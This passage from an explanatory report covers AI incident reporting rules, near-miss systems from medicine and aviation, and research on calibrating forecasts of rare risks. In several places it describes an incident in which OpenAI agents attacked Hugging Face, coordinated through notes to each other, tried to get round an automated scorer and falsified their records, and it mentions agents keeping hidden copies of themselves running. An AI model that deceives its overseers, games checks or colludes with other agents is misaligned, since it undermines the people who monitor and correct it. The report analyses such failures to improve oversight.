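Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the attack on Hugging Face did not count as an incident under the state's law. Nobody was hurt, and without an injury the law covers only a few kinds of event. One is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law excludes deception during a test designed to bring it out.

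KQED and Mission Local both describe the law as excluding incidents during evaluations. The actual exclusion is narrower and covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. OpenAI designed ExploitGym to measure hacking, not deception, so the agents' false records arguably should have counted. But OpenAI found little evidence that the agents were trying to deceive people, not just the automated scorer, and the link to a catastrophe is debatable.

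The EU code fits the attack better because it makes a serious cybersecurity breach reportable even if nobody is hurt. It is less clear how the rules apply to a research model that its developer never releases, but GPT-5.6 Sol was already a public product.

A short deadline does little when the developer is slow to discover an incident. The EU code's five-day deadline starts when a developer learns that its model was involved, which for OpenAI was 20 July. The company told Hugging Face that day and the public the next, so a deadline of 72 hours or 15 days would not have made either announcement earlier. A duty to report near misses might have helped more, though the regulator would still have had to recognise what the report meant. If OpenAI had had to report the compromise of 5 July within 72 hours, a regulator would have known by 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face.

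A report to a regulator may not reach other developers either. California keeps individual reports confidential and will publish anonymous annual summaries from 2027. Confidentiality makes it easier for companies to be frank, but a developer could wait a year to learn something it needs to know within weeks. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

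### Lessons from medicine and aviation

Medicine and aviation have collected reports of rare failures for decades, in different ways. American drug companies must tell the Food and Drug Administration about serious and unexpected adverse events within 15 days of learning of them, even if they doubt that the drug was the cause. Doctors and patients can also report directly. Reports can therefore arrive before anyone has proved that the drug caused the harm, whereas California's definition mostly requires serious harm that an AI model has caused.

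Reports of adverse drug reactions, like AI incident reports, don't show how many uses went without a problem, and most cases are never reported. In a 2006 review of 37 studies, Hazell and Shakir found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions had gone unreported. Drug regulators partly compensate by comparing how large a share of each drug's reports mention a given reaction. Suppose 40 of 200 reports about one AI agent concern deleted files, compared with 100 of 2,000 about all other agents. The shares are 20% and 5%, a ratio of four, which would justify a closer look at the first agent. The ratio doesn't show how often the agent deletes files, and a widely publicised case could inflate it by prompting more people to report the same problem.

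Aviation offers a model for reporting near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had almost hit the same mountain six weeks earlier, after a similar misunderstanding about when it was safe to descend. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others, removed their names and shared the lessons. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations that they report within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

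A similar system for AI could have given the OpenAI staff who saw the agents' messages in May a way to warn people outside their team. NASA's role matters because it cannot punish those who report. But there are only a few leading AI developers, so removing a company's name may not hide its identity. Developers may also fear that details of a failure will reveal how they train their models, whereas airlines have a strong shared interest in preventing crashes.

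The two approaches could work together, with compulsory reports for serious incidents and confidential ones for near misses. Both would need an agreed definition of what to report. An OpenAI spokesperson told ITPro in September that the field had no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour, and the company has since produced its own framework.

Drug regulators often have to estimate how many people took a drug, but an AI developer can count how many tasks its agents attempted and how many of those involved internet access. If each incident report included these numbers, along with the model version, the date of the incident and how staff discovered it, analysts could begin to calculate rates for the incidents that developers detect.

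## How people judge rare risks when feedback is scarce

Incident reports cover only failures that have already happened. Before a release, someone has to judge how likely other failures are, usually with little evidence to check the judgement against. Psychologists have studied such judgements for decades by asking people for probabilities and comparing their answers with what happened.

### Forecasters who soon learn the outcome

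Weather forecasters are the best-known example of good calibration. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from several American programmes that forecasters can give reliable probabilities for rain and temperature. The US Weather Bureau collected a larger dataset of rain forecasts from across the country between April 1967 and March 1968. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, examined a quarter of these data, with more than 16,800 forecasts for each of three periods ahead. The stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 3 percentage points for the nearest period and 5 for the furthest.

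Eight forecasters in Salt Lake City had done worse in 1951, when they made 1,095 predictions of rain and gave probabilities that were too high across most of the range. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that they were naturally hedging, because people complain more about getting wet than about carrying an umbrella they didn't need. Murphy told them that the Bureau's forecasters probably did better because they had used probabilities for years, and because the data came from their everyday work. But the Bureau's forecasters also had other advantages, such as predicting the same kind of event every day, so we can't tell from their record how much of their skill came from feedback.

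Training experiments give more direct evidence. In 1958, Adams and Adams asked 14 people whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and how confident they were in each answer. After each of five sessions, the participants saw how their confidence compared with the share of answers they got right. By the last session, the average gap between the two had shrunk by 48%. Among six people who did the same task without this feedback, the gap grew by 36%.

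### Overconfidence

In a typical calibration experiment, participants choose between two answers to a question and state the probability that they are right. Forty members of the US armed forces answered 50 such questions, such as whether *Playboy* or *Time* had the larger circulation in 1970. They were substantially overconfident, and later studies of research staff and British students gave similar results. In several experiments, people were overconfident about hard questions and underconfident about easy ones.

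People do even worse when they have to give a range. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that between 20% and 50% of true values fell outside ranges that should have contained 98% of them. An evaluator who says that a failure rate is almost certainly between one in a million and one in 100,000 may also be giving too narrow a range.

Knowing a subject well doesn't guarantee good calibration. In 1962, Oskamp asked experienced clinical psychologists, trainees and undergraduates to judge from 200 personality-test profiles whether each patient was in hospital for psychiatric or medical reasons. All three groups were generally overconfident. Some of the students then received feedback on their calibration, and their average confidence fell from 78% to 74%, closer to their accuracy of 68%. Their accuracy didn't change, so they had only learned to judge their own ability better.

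Skill at stating probabilities doesn't always carry over to new tasks. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, found that the benefits of training extended modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of their participants used probabilities well on some tasks before the training.

Without feedback, even someone with good judgement can be poorly calibrated. Suppose an evaluator gives each of 20 models a 10% chance of having a hidden fault. The developer trained all 20 in the same way, so either all of them have the fault or none do. Even if 10% is a reasonable estimate, the observed frequency will be 0% or 100%. If the evaluator learned the result for the first model, they could correct the other 19 estimates. Kadane and Lichtenstein (*A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, 1982) show that people who learn each outcome before making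 the next judgement should always expect to be well calibrated. Without that feedback, they should expect this only if they regard the events as independent. AI models from one developer often share methods and data, so their failures are unlikely to be independent.

### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman studied errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied skilled professionals such as fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein explored their disagreements and found that they mostly agreed. They accept an expert's intuition as skilled only if the environment contains reliable cues to what is going on and the expert has had enough opportunity to learn them.

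Nurses who care for premature babies can sometimes recognise a dangerous infection before blood tests detect it, because infected babies show early signs that the nurses have seen many times. By contrast, political experts in a long study by Philip Tetlock did no better at long-term forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein think large historical events are too complex to forecast that far ahead.

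The same person can be expert at one part of a job and not at another. Weather forecasters, for example, are better at predicting ordinary rain and temperature than hail. Hail may be harder to predict, but forecasters also get less practice with it. Similarly, red-teamers find out within minutes whether an attack works, so they may develop a good sense of which attacks will succeed. They rarely find out how often users create the same situation, so there is much less reason to trust their intuition about how common it is.

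Feeling confident in a judgement does not show that it is sound. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt sure of his judgement of each new candidate. Developers therefore can't assume that evaluators will correct themselves just because they learn how accurate their past judgements were.

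### Small samples and near misses

People who learn about risks from experience may never encounter the rare event that matters. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig and colleagues offered people a choice between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Some participants read these odds, while others learned about the options by pressing buttons to draw as many sample outcomes as they liked before making one real choice.

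Among people who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned from samples. Across the experiment's six problems, the typical participant drew only about 15 samples per problem, seven or eight from each option. Someone who draws seven samples has a 48% chance of never seeing a loss that occurs 10% of the time, in which case the gamble looks free of risk.

In a 2018 meta-analysis of more than 70,000 choices, Wulff and colleagues confirmed that people choose differently when they learn about risks from descriptions than when they learn from samples. Small samples were the largest cause, but some of the difference remained when people had seen representative samples. An engineer who has used a coding agent for months without trouble may therefore underestimate a rare failure, while a colleague who has read a vivid account of one may overestimate it.

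Near misses can have a similar effect, even though people do see them. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked people, including NASA staff, to rate the manager of an imaginary space mission. The manager's decisions were the same in every version. Participants rated the manager about as highly when luck had saved the mission as when nothing had gone wrong, and much lower when the mission failed. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm. Those who knew the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged were more willing to drive, although everyone had the same information about the chance of damage.

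Later work by the same researchers supports the warning by March and colleagues that people can draw opposite conclusions from a near miss. People can become more careful after a near miss that looks like a narrowly avoided disaster, and less careful after one that looks like proof of resilience. The studies mostly used hypothetical choices, and professionals with time to investigate may react differently. Still, the person who writes up a near miss at an AI developer can affect how colleagues respond by choosing whether to describe only the safeguard that worked or also the ones that failed.

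People inside one organisation can disagree widely about a rare risk. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA staff and contractors how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle. Their answers ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers gave the lowest. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

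The space shuttle had completed 24 flights before the *Challenger* disaster. The chance of 24 flights without a loss is 79% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100 and almost 100% if it is 1 in 100,000, so this record had given the managers little reason to abandon the lower estimate. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. If the risk per flight had been 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least two losses would have been about one in a million.

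The engineers were much closer, but the case doesn't show that they were well calibrated. Two losses are compatible with an average risk from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19, and the shuttle changed over the years. A later NASA analysis put the risk on the earliest flights at around 1 in 10, which would mean many engineers had also been too optimistic. Feynman's figures came from informal questions. People also remember the case because it ended in disaster, and cases where engineers worried too much are less likely to become famous.

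### Why rare forecasts are slow to score

To learn whose estimates to trust, a developer needs a way to score them. The simplest score, the share of correct predictions, is misleading for rare events. Murphy (1996) recounts in *The Finley Affair* that the American meteorologist John Finley reported in 1884 that more than 95% of his tornado forecasts were correct. Almost all of the correct forecasts were for no tornado, and someone who always predicted "no tornado" would have been right about 98% of the time. Finley's forecasts were still 36% better than chance, according to *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* from CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre.

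Forecasters who give probabilities usually use a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score to people who state what they believe. The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The log score, which Williams and colleagues used for their simulations, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, and lower is better for both scores.

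Suppose an agent deletes the wrong data in one task in 10,000. One evaluator gives the correct rate, and another says one in a million. On average, the second evaluator's Brier score is worse by only about 0.00000001 per task. Saying 60% when the true probability is 50% worsens the average score by 0.01, a million times as much. An evaluator's average Brier score over a mixture of common and rare events therefore barely reflects their skill on the rare ones.

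The log score separates the two evaluators better, with an average difference of about 0.00036 per task. But until a failure occurs, the evaluator who is wrong by a factor of 100 has the better score, and there is an even chance of seeing no failure in the first 6,900 tasks. The table shows who would be ahead after 30,000 tasks.

| Failures in 30,000 tasks | Chance | Better log score | Better Brier score |
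|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | One in a million | One in a million |
| One | 15% | One in 10,000 | One in a million |
| Two or more | 80% | One in 10,000 | One in 10,000 |

With the log score, the better forecast has a 95% chance of getting the better score after 30,000 tasks. With the Brier score, reaching the same chance takes roughly 100,000 tasks. However, under the log score, an evaluator who says that something is impossible receives an infinite penalty if it happens.

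Even 30,000 tasks test only one judgement about one failure rate. To check whether an evaluator is generally well calibrated at one in 10,000, a developer would need many separate judgements. If each concerned a different yes-or-no event, the developer would need about 30,000 judgements for a 95% chance of seeing even one event happen. An evaluator making ten a day would take about eight years.

Scoring can also discourage useful warnings. CAWCR gives the example of fog at airports, where missing an event is so harmful that forecasters may be right to predict it too often. Squared-error scores penalise this harshly. Murphy (1991), in *Probabilities, odds, and forecasts of rare events*, discusses both overforecasting, a recognised problem with rare and severe weather, and whether forecasts match what forecasters really think. An AI evaluator who believes a risk is one in 100,000 could say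 one in 1,000 to get managers' attention. It would be better to report one in 100,000 and argue separately that this is still too high, because otherwise nobody can use the record to correct later estimates.

### What experts have predicted about AI

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests. One question was whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance on average and experts 8.6%, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did it in July 2025. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute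 says recent results suggest that the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

This is good evidence that both groups expected slower progress. But the four questions weren't independent, because faster progress in language models would affect all of them. Kadane and Lichtenstein's argument implies that four mistakes with a common cause are weaker evidence about people's calibration than four unrelated ones. The questions were also about what AI can do, and someone who underestimates AI's abilities could still overestimate the chance that it causes a disaster.

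The same tournament asked about much rarer and more serious outcomes. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for the median AI expert. Months of discussion and payment for persuasive arguments did little to bring the groups' estimates closer. In a related survey of the public, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI fell from a few per cent to less than one in 10 million when the institute asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples of other rare events. An estimate that can change this much with the form of the answer mostly reflects how people were thinking about small probabilities at the time.

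In a 2025 study of biological risks, the institute asked specialists to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but testing soon showed that an existing OpenAI model already had.

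The study shows that splitting a forecast into parts can be useful, because evaluators could quickly check the prediction about AI's abilities, though not the risk itself. Even if the yearly chance is 1.5%, there is an 86% chance that ten years will pass without such an epidemic, compared with 97% if the yearly chance is 0.3%.

### When tests fall behind

People who set policy for dangerous abilities often get their feedback from tests, and the tests themselves may be late. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model this delay. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and take an evaluator's estimate to be the highest level that any test detects. If a system has passed a danger threshold T and reached level L, the chance that no test reveals it is

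exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from T to L,

where r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at level u. Suppose the system has passed the threshold by half a unit. If the sensitivity is a constant 2 per unit, the tests miss the crossing with a probability of e^(−1), or 37%. If evaluators have few tests at that level and the sensitivity is only 0.5, the figure rises to 78%. With no tests above the threshold, they will never detect the crossing. Bova and colleagues recommend spending on tests for more severe dangers as well as on tests near the level that current systems have reached.

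A follow-up paper, *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025), simulates evaluations from 2025 to 2030. It uses METR's data on how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that AI systems can complete. The simulation assumes that this length doubles about every seven months and that testing a task twice as long costs twice as much. The evaluators aim to notice when AI systems succeed half the time on tasks that take a person about 12 days. When their budget is tight, they drop the longest tasks first.

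Bova compared two ways of reading the results. In the first, evaluators fit a curve showing how success falls as tasks get longer, and use it to estimate the length at which the system would succeed half the time. With this method, they detected the crossing promptly even after large budget cuts. In the second, they add up success rates, giving more weight to longer tasks, and wait for the total to pass a fixed score. This worked well only with nearly the full budget. Otherwise, evaluators noticed the crossing late or, increasingly often, failed to notice it before 2030.

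The comparison favours the first method, because that method fits the same kind of curve that the simulated systems' success rates follow. Real systems may suddenly improve at long tasks, or do well on tests while failing in real work. The simulation also models what systems can do, but many rare failures depend on how they tend to behave. The rate of progress it assumes now looks slow. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a doubling time of about four months for a stricter version of METR's measure. At that rate, the measure would double one and a half times during a six-month delay, compared with less than once at Bova's rate.

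### How far one event should move an estimate

The attack on Hugging Face surprised even people who study misbehaving AI. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, later listed five things she had got wrong before the investigation. She had thought a few agents had escaped separately or one agent had started the others. She had suspected that reports of agents leaving notes for each other were garbled descriptions of the summaries agents write for themselves. She had expected the agents to be looking for answer keys. She had not expected them to risk failing their own tasks to help the group, or to put so much effort into falsifying their records.

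Cotra concluded that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She also thought that within six months, leading agents would probably be capable of keeping a hidden copy of themselves running inside an AI company. Her list is useful because it shows which assumptions failed, though she wrote it after learning the facts. The forecast is harder to assess because it extrapolates from only two points. Investigators had also examined this attack far more closely than most earlier cases, so part of the apparent jump may come from better evidence. It may be impossible to settle whether agents are "capable" of something they haven't done, but a forecast about a specific test could be scored.

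A single event should change an estimate less when the estimate rests on more evidence. Suppose an analyst expects one serious incident per company every ten years, and one happens in the first year. A standard Bayesian calculation treats the original estimate as if it were earlier data. If the estimate came from ten incidents in 100 years of company records, the new total is 11 in 101 years, and the estimated rate hardly changes. If it was a guess worth only one year of records, the total goes from 0.1 incidents in one year to 1.1 in two, and the rate rises more than fivefold. In early 2026, most estimates of serious AI incidents were closer to the guess than to the estimate based on long records.

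The cause of an incident also affects which risk estimates should change. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the security company Recorded Future, blames how OpenAI managed its systems and warns against inflated claims about the attack. If this is right, analysts should raise their estimates a lot for companies with similar controls and much less for well-contained agents. But poor controls can't fully explain why the agents tried to get round the scorer, and METR had already documented deliberate misbehaviour at four companies. An analyst could reasonably change the estimate a lot for tests with weak containment and less for ordinary use.

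### Ways to improve judgements

One remedy is to give evaluators regular feedback by asking them questions that resolve soon, such as whether a monitor will confirm more than 20 forbidden delete commands in the next month. Training can also help. In a study of four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments, Chang and colleagues (2016) found that a short course in probabilistic reasoning improved accuracy by 6% to 11% compared with a control group.

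The main objection is that skill on frequent events may not carry over to rare ones. Someone could be excellent at telling a 30% chance from a 40% chance but have no idea whether a risk is one in 10,000 or one in a million. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's finding of limited transfer supports this concern, as does the difference between rain and hail forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute also found little relation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term catastrophe.

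Good short-term questions are also hard to write. *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* describes an attempt to forecast whether AI companies would keep their safety commitments, and reports that many of the commitments, such as Google DeepMind's list of protections it "may" apply, were too vague.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the organisers know but the experts don't. Each expert gives a range for every answer, and the weight depends on how often the ranges contain the truth and how narrow they are. If an expert's 90% ranges contain only five of ten true values, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated person would do that badly less than 0.2% of the time. Colson and Cooke (2017) checked 33 studies by holding back some of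 the test questions, and found that weighting by performance beat equal weights in 26.

For AI, the test questions could be about failure rates that a developer has measured but not yet published. These would identify experts who are wildly overconfident about ordinary rates. But 10 or 20 questions can't show who is right about a one-in-a-million event, and the method could give most of the weight to a specialist in common failures who has never thought about sabotage.

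Karger and colleagues (2021) proposed reciprocal scoring for questions that nobody can resolve in time. It rewards forecasters for predicting the median answer of another group of skilled forecasters working separately. If each group expects the other to reason carefully, its best strategy is to do the same. On questions with known outcomes, forecasters scored this way were about as accurate as those scored on the outcomes.

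But agreement is only a proxy for accuracy. If both groups underestimate AI progress, as superforecasters and experts did in 2022, a forecaster who sees the mistake will lose points for correcting it. Someone with private evidence of a new kind of failure also has little reason to use it unless the other group has it too. So the method seems better suited to encouraging careful work on a familiar question than to finding dangers that most people have missed.

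The remaining remedy is to record forecasts of failure rates before release and compare them with the actual rates afterwards, as Williams and colleagues did with their simulations. Safety staff could add their own estimates before seeing the simulation's. After several releases, the developer would know whether the staff's estimates were more accurate than the simulation's. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a method by Shuford and Brown that fits a line to a person's past forecasts and outcomes, then uses it to correct new forecasts.

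Such a correction is safest within the range of probabilities that produced it. An evaluator whose estimates were three times too low for 1% risks might be 100 times too low for one-in-a-million risks, or not too low at all. Developers also change a model when a forecast looks alarming, so the most alarming forecasts may never get a fair test. They can preserve some of the evidence by keeping the original version, running it on the same stored conversations, and hiding the outcomes from whoever made the forecast.
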